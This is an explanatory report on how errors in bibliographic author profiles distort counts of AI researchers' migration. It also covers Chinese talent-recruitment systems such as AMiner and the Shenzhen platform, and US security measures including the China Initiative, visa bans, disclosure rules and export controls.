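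Two professors called Davide Rossi taught at the University of Bologna in 2022, one in electronics and the other in computer science. To find the electronics professor's profile, Tuccari and colleagues relied largely on citations. They compared the references in the papers in each candidate profile with those of 271 Italian academics in electronics. The overlap was 92% for the right profile and 6% for the wrong one. The method depended on an official record of each professor's field, which a recruiter looking abroad often won't have.

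Other researchers use language models to find mistakes in existing profiles. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation*, compared AMiner with Microsoft Academic Graph, whose contents OpenAlex later took over. The two databases differed on about 10% of the assignments in the WhoIsWho data. In one case, AMiner assigned a paper to Quanquan Gu of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), while Microsoft's database assigned it to someone with the same name at Zhejiang University. AMiner was probably wrong, because the paper was in a different field from the UCLA researcher's other work.

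Their system measures the overlap between two profiles by dividing the number of shared papers by the number in the larger profile. If AMiner has a profile with 40 papers and the other database has merged the same 40 with 60 by a namesake, the overlap is 40%. A low figure suggests that at least one database has made a mistake, and a language model then checks whether the paper fits the AMiner profile. AMiner uses the system to help its human checkers.

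A language model can also apply a bad rule consistently. *RATE* (2026), a system for matching papers with peer reviewers, instructs a model to treat people with the same name and the same main institution as one author. This rule would split every researcher who changed jobs into separate authors and merge namesakes at large universities. For example, Harzing found a "Yang Wang" at Fudan University in Shanghai who apparently worked in neurosurgery, mechanical engineering, urology and several other departments.

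### How accurate the databases are

Results on a benchmark don't show how accurate a database's published profiles are. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) tests the author numbers that Clarivate and OpenAlex assign. Zhao and Chen selected 900 researchers from each of China, the United States and Europe who had published in leading journals between 2019 and 2023. The sample covered life sciences, mathematics and physics, and information and electronics, and included people with few papers as well as people with many. They used a language model with web search to help establish which papers each researcher had written.

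| | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with several Clarivate numbers | 147 (16%) | 104 (12%) | 112 (12%) |
| Researchers with no Clarivate number | 30 (3%) | 14 (2%) | 9 (1%) |
| Clarivate numbers shared by several people | 40 | 5 | 171 |
| Researchers with several OpenAlex numbers | 87 (10%) | 54 (6%) | Not stated |
| Researchers with no OpenAlex number | 72 (8%) | 108 (12%) | Not stated |

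Both databases split Chinese researchers across several ID numbers more often than American ones. Zhao and Chen report 171 ID numbers in Europe that are shared by more than one researcher, but don't explain this result, which is surprising because Chinese names should be harder to tell apart. They write that 104 Europeans have several Clarivate numbers, but their breakdown adds up to 112.

Zhao and Chen chart precision and recall but don't state most of the percentages. They describe OpenAlex's precision as "not high" in any of the three regions. Its recall was above 90% in information and electronics, the field closest to AI. OpenAlex is therefore more likely to add a stranger's papers to an AI researcher's profile than to omit the researcher's own.

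The real error rates for Chinese names are probably higher than these figures. Zhao and Chen dropped every name that had more than three email addresses, which removed the most ambiguous names. They also looked only at journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Separately, OpenAlex had the wrong publication year for 162 of the 463 papers that Zhao and Chen checked, so using a paper to date a researcher's move can give the wrong year.

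Porter compared OpenAlex with Dimensions, another large database, using the publication records of 30 institutions. Those records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the institutions' researchers, and 69.6% for Dimensions. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions, so the comparison is not neutral. An unconfirmed attribution may also be correct, since an institution's own records may be incomplete. But when Porter counted the profiles reliable enough to keep, Dimensions had more at every institution.

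Some profiles clearly can't belong to one person. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites a "Xiaohong Chen" on OpenAlex with 19,030 publications and an h-index of 254, which a recruiter would notice at once. A profile that mixes two ordinary careers is much harder to spot. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, says it is common for profiles to list dozens of employers, including many where the person never worked.

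### How merged profiles create false moves

Wrongly merging a fairly small share of profiles can ruin a count of migrants. Suppose that a database contains 10,000 profiles and that 300 of them belong to people who moved abroad. If the database wrongly merges 5% of the other 9,700 with the profile of a namesake in another country, it creates 0.05 × 9,700 = 485 false moves, more than the number of real ones.

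Even if the analyst finds all 300 real moves, the total comes to 785, and only 38% of the people counted as moving actually moved. The measured migration rate is almost 8%, when the true rate is 3%. Because so few people move, false moves outnumber real ones in this example whenever the database wrongly merges the records of more than 3.1% of the people who stayed.

Splitting one researcher's papers across several profiles has the opposite effect, because it hides real moves. These omissions might offset some of the false moves and bring the total closer to the truth, but the list would then lack some real migrants and still include too many false ones.

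The two-paper rule that Siraj and colleagues used filters out a single stray paper, but not a namesake who publishes regularly. The stricter rule that Shvadron and colleagues tried also guards against namesakes, but it misses more real moves.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Porter notes, merging errors are concentrated among common names, and therefore in particular countries. A researcher called Wang Wei in California is much more likely to have a namesake in Beijing than in Rome. Merging would therefore create false moves mainly between the United States and China, the route that matters most to policymakers. In a study of a small group, such as the researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, a few wrong merges could change the result.

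### ORCID and its limits

ORCID, which launched in 2012, lets researchers identify themselves. A researcher registers for an iD and gives it to a journal when submitting a paper. With the researcher's permission, new papers can then appear on the ORCID record automatically, and the researcher can add others by hand. When an ORCID record and a database's profile list exactly the same papers, Porter treats the match as independent evidence that the profile is right.

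The main limit of ORCID iDs is that not every researcher has one. One in ten OpenAlex profiles includes an iD. The share is probably higher among active AI researchers, because many profiles without one will belong to people who published once or twice, or will hold only part of one person's work. US research-security rules have also made such identifiers compulsory for some researchers. But She and colleagues note that senior researchers, who established themselves before ORCID existed, are less likely to have one, as are researchers in some disciplines. Other people avoid ORCID for privacy reasons, since a permanent number makes it easier to follow someone from job to job.

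An author with an ORCID iD can still have an incorrect profile. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found that OpenAlex sometimes attaches the wrong iD to an author. OpenAlex had also split one researcher, Lijun Sun, across five profiles. A check of prolific authors found 164 possible splits, but correcting all of them would have added at most 0.15% to the links between co-authors, too little to matter much in a study of the whole field. Such errors can still matter a great deal to the researchers affected.

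Zhao and Chen avoided testing on ORCID users because people who maintain their own records may differ from everyone else. Shvadron and colleagues tested their rules against ORCID job histories, so the rules may be less accurate for people who don't keep an ORCID record. AI researchers' OpenReview profiles are a partial substitute for these records.

### Guessing origin from names

Even a perfect author profile usually doesn't include nationality, so some analysts use researchers' names to guess where they come from. The study of Young Thousand Talents in *Science*, for example, compared recruits with early-career researchers in the United States who had Chinese surnames. Such guesses can also help identify authors. Sun and colleagues describe a 2016 program called Beard that used the likely ethnic origin of a name to help determine whether two papers had the same author.

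Harzing used personal knowledge and several online tools to sort names into groups such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Indian, but gives no error rate. Some names were impossible to place with confidence. "Ali" could be Arab, Pakistani or Indian, and Harzing counted "Lee" as Korean, although some Chinese families outside mainland China spell Li that way.

The error rate of a program that sorts names doesn't measure how often a surname misleads about where a researcher comes from. Suppose that 1,000 researchers at US universities have Chinese surnames and that a program recognizes all of them correctly. If 300 of them grew up in the United States, Singapore or elsewhere outside China, a count that treats all 1,000 as coming from China misclassifies 30% of them. Harzing's Chinese group deliberately includes spellings from Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia, and Harzing warns that a name doesn't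 reveal nationality. The group suited Harzing's purpose, which was to see which names databases confuse, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding which country trained a researcher, and weaker still for judging a visa application.

Looking up where each person earned their first degree is slower and can still mislead, but it relies on what the person did rather than on ancestry.

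## From author profiles to recruiting lists, 2017 to 2026

Chinese employers had to find their own candidates for the talent programs, and many knew too few people overseas to do it well. In AI, most of the candidates were overseas. The *Report of Smart Talent Development* (2021), from the Tsinghua University–Chinese Academy of Engineering Joint Research Center for Knowledge Intelligence, cites a 2017 white paper that put the number of AI academics and students worldwide at about 100,000. Of the 367 universities that the white paper linked to AI research, 168 were in the United States and 20 were in China.

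The joint center wrote its report partly to promote a product. AMiner already had profiles of researchers around the world, and its "smart talent" system used the profiles to find people, rank them and estimate how hard they would be to recruit.

### What AMiner offered recruiters

The joint center explains the system through three customers, all apparently invented. One is Li, who works in a city's organization department, the party office that handles personnel, and has to recruit overseas experts in fields such as advanced manufacturing. Without the system, Li would ask colleagues for names and have specialists assess them. This method reaches few people and depends on whom the colleagues know.

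Li enters a research field in AMiner and filters the results by location, language and awards. Li can also upload a list of names and get an assessment of each person's influence, potential and reputation. The most promising people go on a watch list. The system then collects news about them and the people close to them, such as spouses, teachers, students and colleagues, and sends Li the important items. Li can use these to follow a target's movements and look for a chance to make contact.

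Another customer is Chen, a dean who needs someone to lead a new data-science program. Chen's colleagues have suggested only people with secure posts elsewhere who don't want to move. AMiner searches worldwide, estimates how likely each candidate is to leave their job, and shows which candidates are connected to someone at Chen's university. A simulator forecasts how the department's funding, collaborations and influence would change if a candidate joined. A warning function estimates which of the university's own staff might leave and where they might go.

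The last customer, Wang, manages a technology company's fund for student inventors in China. Wang gets alerts about student teams that publish at leading conferences, and can see which other employers have contacted them.

The system drew on 230 million papers and 130 million scholar profiles. People had checked more than a million of the profiles by hand, slightly under 1%. Each profile included the person's education, jobs and collaborators, and seven scores, including the h-index. The system used factors such as language and country to estimate how hard each person would be to recruit, and searched their contacts for someone who could make it easier. It also estimated a cost based on the person's standing, titles and awards.

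The invented researcher with six papers would probably look easy to recruit because of her ties to Beijing, although she has no intention of leaving California. If the database had split her career into two profiles, Li might even take her for a Toronto academic who stopped publishing in 2022.

The joint center gives no accuracy figures for its forecasts of who will move, but even a poor forecast could save a recruiter time. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 specialists in a field would accept a job in China, and that the system flags 30 of them along with 190 of the 950 who would refuse. Of the 220 people flagged, about 14% would accept, compared with 5% of the whole field. Most of those contacted would still refuse, and the recruiter would miss 20 willing people, but would need far fewer emails for each success.

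The same forecast would do more harm if a university used it on its own staff. If 50 of a university's 1,000 researchers were about to leave, the same error rates would lead it to wrongly suspect 190 of the other 950.

The joint center also describes four systems for real but unnamed customers. Two were for recruitment, one for a university and one for a company. Of the other two, a national ministry used one to choose reviewers for research projects, and a university used the other to find outside experts to judge promotions. The joint center lists "psychological" profiles among the tools it had in mind, but its description of the product includes nothing like them.

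### From Tsinghua to Zhipu

Like AMiner, the Beijing company Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) grew out of research at Tsinghua. By January 2022, Zhipu was presenting AMiner as its own research-information platform. Zhipu AI's *Analysis Report Of The World's Most Influential AI Scholar (AI 2000)* (2022) also advertised a consulting department that would study a field's researchers for clients and check the technical background of people and institutions.

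Zhipu is now much better known for its language models. It raised about HK$4.35 billion (roughly $560 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examines what the company told investors. Zhipu's main business was selling access to its models, and AMiner was one of five named clients, which used the models to summarize and write documents. This suggests that Zhipu and AMiner had become more separate since 2022.

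Zhipu also sells to the Chinese state. In the first nine months of 2025, telecommunications companies, many of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of Zhipu's revenue from customers that run its models on their own computers, and other public-sector clients provided 29.4%. These figures are for language models, so they don't show how much any government paid for data on researchers.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine related companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organizations that the government considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers now need a license to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse it. The department said the companies' AI research had helped modernize China's military (Federal Register, 2025). It did not mention AMiner or the recruitment of scientists.

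Zhipu said that it "strongly opposes" the decision and that the decision had no factual basis, Cash (2025) reported for Reuters in *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*. The company also said the listing would not materially affect its business, in a statement that Geopolitechs (2025) reproduced. Zhipu was still on the list in April 2026, according to Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a compilation of official records. The listing limits what suppliers can send to Zhipu, but it doesn't prevent anyone in China from searching for researchers on AMiner.

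### The AI 2000 list

AMiner's best-known ranking of researchers is AI 2000, which a team at Tsinghua and its partners first published in 2020. It names the 100 most influential scholars of the past decade in each of 20 fields. Its broad definition of AI includes databases, chips and computer networks as well as machine learning. Some people appear in more than one field, so the 2,000 places in 2022 went to 1,898 people.

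People working in the United States held 1,146 places in 2022, and those in China held 232. Zhipu AI also counted 628 places held by scholars of Chinese ethnicity. Of those places, 49% belonged to people working in the United States and 37% to people working in China. The company called these scholars an important and valuable "talent resource" for China.

Zhipu AI does not explain how it identified ethnicity. A group defined by ethnicity can include people who have never lived in China, so counting them all as a Chinese resource overstates the number of likely recruits.

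The number of places held by each institution also changed surprisingly fast for a ranking based on ten years of work:

| Institution | Places in 2021 | Places in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 135 | 181 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 65 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 65 | 44 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 55 | 27 |
| Tsinghua University | 39 | 20 |

Ten of the Tsinghua scholars on the 2022 list were new to it, so the university kept at most ten of its 39 places from the year before. Job changes alone can hardly explain why Tsinghua and Berkeley both lost about half their places in one year. Changes in the ranking method, or in the employers that AMiner assigned to people, probably contributed. These shifts matter less to a recruiter who only wants a list of names than to a government that uses the totals to decide which fields or employers need help.

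### Shanghai's policy brief

Shanghai received advice of this kind in April 2024, in a brief for policymakers from the Shanghai Science and Technology Development Research Center, *需关注上海 AI 顶尖人才的学术化倾向与产业界缺位* (2024). Its title describes a concern that the city's top AI people lean towards universities and are missing from industry. The brief is based on a project at the Shanghai University of Engineering Science about recruiting AI talent from overseas.

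The project team used AMiner data to select the 100 most influential people in AI. Of these, 71 were in the United States and 11 in China. At least 41 of the 71 worked in companies. The team also looked at the top 100 in individual fields and found 15 people in Shanghai. It placed 12 of them in academia and only three in industry. None were on the lists for robotics or human–computer interaction.

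With so few people, one or two doubtful entries make a difference. The three in industry include Tang Xiaoou, a founder of the AI company SenseTime, whom the brief marks as deceased. The 12 academics include Yang Zhilin, listed under a Shanghai institute and Tsinghua, although he had founded the AI company Moonshot in 2023. Papers often list an academic address for someone who has since started a company. If this happens regularly, the data will overstate the problem named in the brief's title.

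The brief recommends that Shanghai keep track of certain people overseas and bring in their expertise when the time is right. It puts the most emphasis on researchers who connect groups that would otherwise have little contact. Network analysts measure this with betweenness centrality, which is based on how often a person falls on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other researchers.

Suppose three researchers in Shanghai have all written papers with each other, as have three in Toronto, but nobody in one group has written with anybody in the other. A seventh researcher has written with all six. The six can form 15 pairs, nine of which have one person from each city. For each of those nine pairs, the shortest chain of co-authors passes through the seventh researcher, who therefore scores 9 out of 15, or 0.6. The other six score zero. The seventh researcher could be a valuable recruit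 even with few citations, because they can introduce the two groups to each other.

This measure is very sensitive to merged profiles. If a database combines a Wang Wei in Shanghai with a Wang Wei in Toronto, the merged profile looks like one person who connects the two cities. Someone would have to check each profile by hand before acting on it.

The brief also tracked where the top 25 people in each field had studied. It counted 13 moves out of Shanghai and none in, compared with 65 moves into San Francisco and 12 out. The project team concluded that future AI researchers get a good first degree in Shanghai and then leave for stronger graduate schools elsewhere.

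### Talent maps in Shanghai and Shenzhen

In November 2024, the Shanghai district of Xuhui launched a "global AI talent map". The Shanghai government's *Xuhui district unveils global AI talent map* (2024) describes it as a system to "track and identify top AI talent worldwide" and to find experts for particular projects using a large AI model. At the same event, the district announced funding of up to 30 million yuan ($4.14 million) for teams that start companies. The announcement of the map does not give its data source or name anyone found with it.

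Some systems with a similar name have little to do with finding people overseas. In September 2025, Shanghai's talent bureau signed a contract worth 1,147,500 yuan (about $160,000) for administrative software in the city's "smart talent" program. The Shanghai Municipal Talent Work Bureau's *人才服务管理“一件事”大系统建设项目合同书* (2025) required the contractor to combine scattered systems and make the city's services for skilled workers easier to use. It doesn't mention a search for foreign researchers.

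The system that has attracted the most attention abroad belongs to the International Science and Technology Information Center in Shenzhen, a city-run organization approved in 2021. CSET's *International Science and Technology Information Center* (2024) is a translation of the center's description of itself. The center offers the city's researchers free access to journals and databases from Elsevier, Clarivate, Springer Nature and Wiley. It also has a "smart talent" service that covers "search, evaluation, recruitment, and hiring". Its intended customers include government agencies, companies, universities and "talent groups", which are state-owned recruitment firms.

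Newsweek made the system widely known as "Supermind", a name a state-controlled Shenzhen newspaper had already used. Its report was out by the end of February 2024, when Science Times (2024) summarized it. The report drew on the center's public statements and on an anonymous person who knew the project. The best-known figure, $280 million, came only from the anonymous person.

| Claim about the Shenzhen system | Where it comes from |
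|---|---|
| It helps employers to search for, evaluate, recruit and hire researchers | The center's website |
| It will cover 130 million scholars, 300 million papers and 120 million patents | The platform's own description, as Newsweek reported it |
| It cost $280 million, mostly from the Shenzhen government | The anonymous person |
| Users can ask for five top experts in an area and then approach them all | The anonymous person |
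| China will use it to place people in particular foreign laboratories | A prediction by Kevin Gamache, who runs research security at Texas A&M University |

The official statements alone show that Shenzhen wanted a tool for recruiting scientists around the world, but not that the tool works well. Shenzhen probably used AMiner's profiles instead of compiling its own, and would have inherited their errors. The platform's figure of 130 million scholars matches one AMiner had claimed three years earlier. Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen also helped build the platform, and a university fund linked to AMiner offered grants for it.

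The center planned to concentrate on eight areas, ranging from synthetic biology to quantum physics. AI was not one of them, and the closest was "brain science and brain-like intelligence". But the center's talent service was supposed to cover every field, so recruiters could presumably still use it to find AI researchers.

Tyler Du, the center's operations director, declined Newsweek's interview request, saying the staff were too busy, and did not answer follow-up emails. The center has been more open about its statistics. In 2024, it presented a study with Tsinghua and others which found that Shenzhen and Hong Kong had the fastest-growing research workforces among the innovation centers compared, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The study counts researchers by city, which doesn't require contacting them.

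Neither these official descriptions nor Newsweek's report names a researcher whom an employer found through such a system and then hired. The closest case is Wang, the manager in AMiner's sales example, who recruits several students but is apparently invented. Employers rarely explain how they first heard of someone, so there may be successful cases that no one can trace. Such a system would also be most useful for finding less famous people, since a Chinese company can find a well-known researcher at OpenAI without searching 130 million profiles.

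### How companies recruit from papers and conferences

AI companies can find many candidates at conferences. NeurIPS had about 25,000 attendees in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2015, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was one of the main sponsors and had a recruiting booth where staff spoke English and Chinese. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou, three other Chinese technology companies, also had booths and hoped to attract people who might return to China.

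State-backed laboratories also recruit around the NeurIPS conference. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI lab to host talent exchange in Canada* (2024) announced that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory would hold an event in Vancouver during NeurIPS 2024. The laboratory was recruiting worldwide in areas such as large models, trustworthy AI and robots that learn from the physical world. Recruiters at an event like this don't have to predict who is willing to move, because the people who register have already shown some interest.

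A recruiter can also start from an author list. A company that wants someone who can make a large model cheaper to train might begin with the 300 names on the invented researcher's 2025 model report. Since the names are in alphabetical order, the recruiter would have to look up each person's earlier papers and keep only those who had been first author of one on the subject. Our researcher would stay on the list because of her NeurIPS papers from 2020 and 2024, but the recruiter would drop a colleague who had done equally good work and never published it.

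The recruiter could then look for shared co-authors among the company's own staff and ask one to make an introduction. Job histories, which workforce-data companies such as Revelio Labs collect on a large scale, can show who has left since the report came out. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Newsweek that some private US companies were already using AI to sort open scientific information "to good effect".

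Companies could make this harder by publishing reports under the company's name alone, which would deny rivals a partial staff list. This would protect recent graduates best, since they may have no other papers. It would do much less to hide senior researchers, whose earlier papers and conference profiles would still be public. It would also hurt the researchers who go uncredited, because published work helps them get their next job. A company that refused to credit its researchers might therefore find it harder to hire them.

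Some researchers have moved from leading US laboratories to Chinese companies. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Yang Zhilin, one of the 15 people in the Shanghai brief, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot. Nikkei Asia doesn't attribute either move to a database or a list, and both men were prominent enough for an employer to find them without one.

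The students Nikkei Asia interviewed at NeurIPS talked mostly about the work and politics. One from the University of Toronto visited ByteDance's booth because the company was among the few using AI to speed up scientific discovery. A Chinese student at Princeton was considering a job at ByteDance and said it was possible to work at the frontier of AI "back in China, too". A Chinese employer was also more attractive to the student because of a rumor that Microsoft's researchers in Beijing couldn't use the same cloud services as those in the United States.

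### The dispute over consent

When researchers publish papers for others to read and use, they aren't agreeing to let a foreign government rank them, estimate what it would cost to hire them or follow their movements. Most would have no way of knowing they were on AMiner's watch list. The case for requiring consent is even stronger for a researcher's spouse, who may never have published anything but whose news the system would also collect.

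One reply is that the information is public and everyone uses it. Newsweek reported that the CIA was building its own AI tool to gather open-source information. Randy Nixon, who led the agency's open-source division, had confirmed the tool in 2023, and a person familiar with the matter said it would cover science and technology. Hannas thought it logical for both the United States and China to build such systems, given their rivalry. The Shenzhen center also relies on databases owned by Western publishers. If it is wrong for the center to search them for scientists, it is hard to see why a US company or a Canadian university should be free to do so.

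Gamache had seen nothing comparable to the Shenzhen platform, and pointed out that it openly advertised both intelligence gathering and recruitment. He said the US government might have something similar, but if so it was not public. In April 2023, China also restricted foreign access to its main academic database, China National Knowledge Infrastructure, so Chinese recruiters can search Western papers more easily than Western recruiters can search Chinese ones. That is a fair complaint about unequal access, but it has little to do with consent, because a researcher in Toronto has given no more permission to the CIA than to Shenzhen.

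The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies even to personal data that is already public. An organization that collects such data from a source other than the person normally has to tell them within a month, unless this would take disproportionate effort. In many cases the person can then object. The regulation also covers organizations outside the EU if they monitor the behavior of people inside it. Tracking a scientist in Paris on a watch list would probably count as monitoring, but listing the scientist's papers might not. A European regulator would have great difficulty enforcing these rules against a Chinese city government.

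China's own Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, ten months after the joint center's report. It lets organizations make reasonable use of information people have already made public, unless the person refuses, and requires consent when the use would have a major effect on the person's rights. The Shanghai Municipal Talent Work Bureau required its contractor to follow this law and to use the data only for the purposes of the contract. Researchers overseas can do little with the right to refuse if nobody tells them that they are in the database.

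Searching papers is easy to defend on the grounds that the records are public. Authors expect strangers to look up their work, and they can ignore unwanted job offers. That defense is much less convincing for the other services AMiner offered. A forecast that someone is about to resign is not a public record, and it could damage that person's position if their employer saw it.

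## Investigations, export controls and security screening, from 2018

Officials can refuse an AI researcher a visa or a grant because of the same publication record that recruiters use to find that person. The United States has gone furthest in restricting Chinese researchers. Since 2018 it has used prosecutions, visa bans, disclosure rules and export controls, but only some of these depend on knowing what a person has published and with whom.

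### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018. Its stated aim, according to a letter from Chu and Hirono to congressional colleagues, was to find and prosecute people engaged in trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. Prosecutors also charged about two dozen academics, according to *US professor Feng ‘Franklin’ Tao wins reversal of conviction*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. They mostly accused these academics of hiding a Chinese job or grant from a US university or funder, rather than theft.

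Several of the best-known cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA about his research grants, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

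In April 2022, a jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, all related to work in China. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive the university or the funding agencies of anything, according to *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022). An appeals court reversed the false-statement conviction in July 2024 by a vote of two to one, according to ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*.

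These victories came late for the people involved. Chen said his family went through "a living hell" for 371 days, a statement the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) quoted in a letter against reviving the initiative. Han reported in *Chinese-born scientist in US tells of ‘fear and desperation’ from Trump-era convictions* that Tao counted 1,786 days of "fear and desperation".

Other convictions held, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury found guilty in December 2021 of lying about his part in Thousand Talents. The National Academies also cite US Senate staff, who reported in 2019 that federal agencies had caught members of talent programs downloading sensitive research files before returning to China. The staff reported that other members had put false information in grant applications or failed to disclose money from the Chinese government.

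Yet only 3% of economic-espionage court cases involved university workers, according to a study described by MIT Technology Review in 2021. The most common targets were technology companies (23%) and manufacturers (21%). Court cases cover only detected thefts, however, and universities have fewer secrets to steal because they publish most of their research.

The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He said that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work, but that grouping cases under the name "China Initiative" had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also said academics feared that prosecutions over grant paperwork were damaging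 US science.

The department did not entirely stop prosecuting such cases. Under the new policy, Olsen's division would supervise these cases and consider whether the researcher had acted deliberately, whether the omission mattered and whether it affected national or economic security. A researcher who voluntarily corrected an old form would be less likely to face charges.

Some members of Congress have tried to bring back the China Initiative. In September 2025, a House committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package and, in the accompanying report, directed the Justice Department to restore the initiative's policies. Lawmakers removed that language in January 2026, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). Chemistry World's *Bid to resurrect US government’s controversial ‘China Initiative’ fails* attributes the defeat to opposition from universities and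 Asian American groups.

### Visa bans and revocations

President Trump signed Proclamation 10043 at the end of May 2020, and it took effect that June. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on a student or exchange visa for graduate study or research if they have worked for, studied at or received money from an organization that supports China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Unlike a prosecution, it does not require proof that the person did anything wrong. Undergraduates and US permanent residents are exempt.

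The government has not published a full list of the organizations the proclamation covers. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, assuming it applied to 11 universities with close ties to the Chinese military. President Biden left it in place, and it was still in force in Trump's second term.

The addresses on a researcher's old papers make it easy to check for ties to a barred university. A co-author's address isn't enough, because the proclamation applies to a person's own ties. The invented researcher with six papers would therefore not be barred for having once published with someone at a military-run institute. As a Malaysian citizen, she would be exempt anyway.

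In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, which presumably included AI. By August, Trump was saying that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. That month, the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 visas of students from all countries during the year, mostly because they had overstayed or broken the law. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many Chinese AI researchers lost a visa on security grounds.

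### What researchers have to disclose

Two other measures apply to researchers already in the country, whatever their nationality. In January 2021, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It requires research funding agencies to make applicants disclose their other jobs, their outside funding and any part in a foreign government's talent program. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money also need a security program that covers matters such as foreign travel and computer security.

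NSPM-33 also promotes persistent identifiers such as ORCID iDs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has required an ORCID iD from the leading researchers on its grant applications since January 2026. An identifier prevents mix-ups between researchers with the same name. It also makes it easier for a funder to find a paper that lists an employer missing from the application, and to ask why it was left out.

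The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 bars people in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federally funded research projects. Lieber's crime was lying about his program, but the newer rules disqualify even researchers who have declared their participation in a malign one.

A program counts as malign only if its sponsor is based in a country of concern (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) or appears on a Defense Department list, and if the recruit must do certain things in return for money, a title or another benefit. The law's examples of these include transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting other people, hiding the arrangement from a US employer, and signing a contract that is almost impossible to leave. Giving a talk at a Chinese conference or writing a paper with a Chinese colleague does not normally count.

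The law mainly affects part-time recruits, since someone who moves to China full-time no longer needs a US grant. A university can have trouble recognizing a malign program from its name, so a careful university would have to read the contract. According to the National Academies, the Defense Department stopped updating its lists of Chinese programs because the names changed so often.

### How a conversation can count as an export

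US export rules apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The Commerce Department can require a license before the person sees a drawing, opens a file or hears an explanation.

Suppose that the invented researcher's employer starts designing AI chips and wants to show her an unpublished manufacturing process. The company would have to work through four questions:

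1. Is the process controlled? The department lists technologies by what they help people develop, produce or use. Some chip-making methods are on the list, but general knowledge of how to train a neural network is not.
2. Is she a "foreign person"? She is if she holds a work visa. If she has a US green card or has been granted asylum, there is no deemed export.
3. Which country counts as the destination? The rules use the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. She is a Malaysian citizen, so the answer is Malaysia, despite her degree from Beijing. If she became a permanent resident of Canada during her time in Toronto, it is Canada.
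4. Would the company need a license to send the process to that country? If so, it normally needs one before showing it to her.

A colleague from China might need a license to see a process that she could see without one. A company that relied on her publication record would get the third question wrong, because the record points to China.

Her NeurIPS papers raise no such problem, because the rules don't cover published information. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided they haven't agreed to secrecy for commercial or security reasons. This exemption can cover a company's work, but it would not cover the internal system she spent 2023 building, since the company never intends to describe it in public. A university can also lose the exemption if it lets a sponsor block publication.

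Exempting open work makes practical sense. Anyone in Beijing can read a published paper, so requiring a license to share it with a Chinese student in Boston would protect nothing. An ordinary university laboratory also could not run if every discussion needed a license. The exemption is weakest before publication, when a visitor may learn practical details that never reach the paper.

When the Commerce Department restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirement on the related technology. But it required US citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping to make advanced chips at certain plants in China.

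The rules on the chips themselves have loosened somewhat. In January 2026, the department began considering sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The department also tried to control exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. In January 2025, it issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. AI companies therefore rely heavily on contracts and trade-secret law to protect what their employees know.

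### Checking people through their papers

Investigators use publication records mainly to look for undeclared ties. The US National Science Foundation checks the jobs and funding that researchers report against their papers and patents. The Defense Department reviews the people named in research proposals for links to organizations on its lists. Universities run similar checks on applicants and visitors, often with commercial software. Strider and Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database, sell research-security services.

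In 2024, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported finding about 8,800 papers that acknowledged US Defense Department funding and had a co-author in China. More than 2,000 had a co-author at an institution tied to China's defense industry. Such counts can reveal a pattern that no university would see in its own records, but they don't establish whether anyone broke a rule. Much of this work was probably fundamental research that its authors could legally share.

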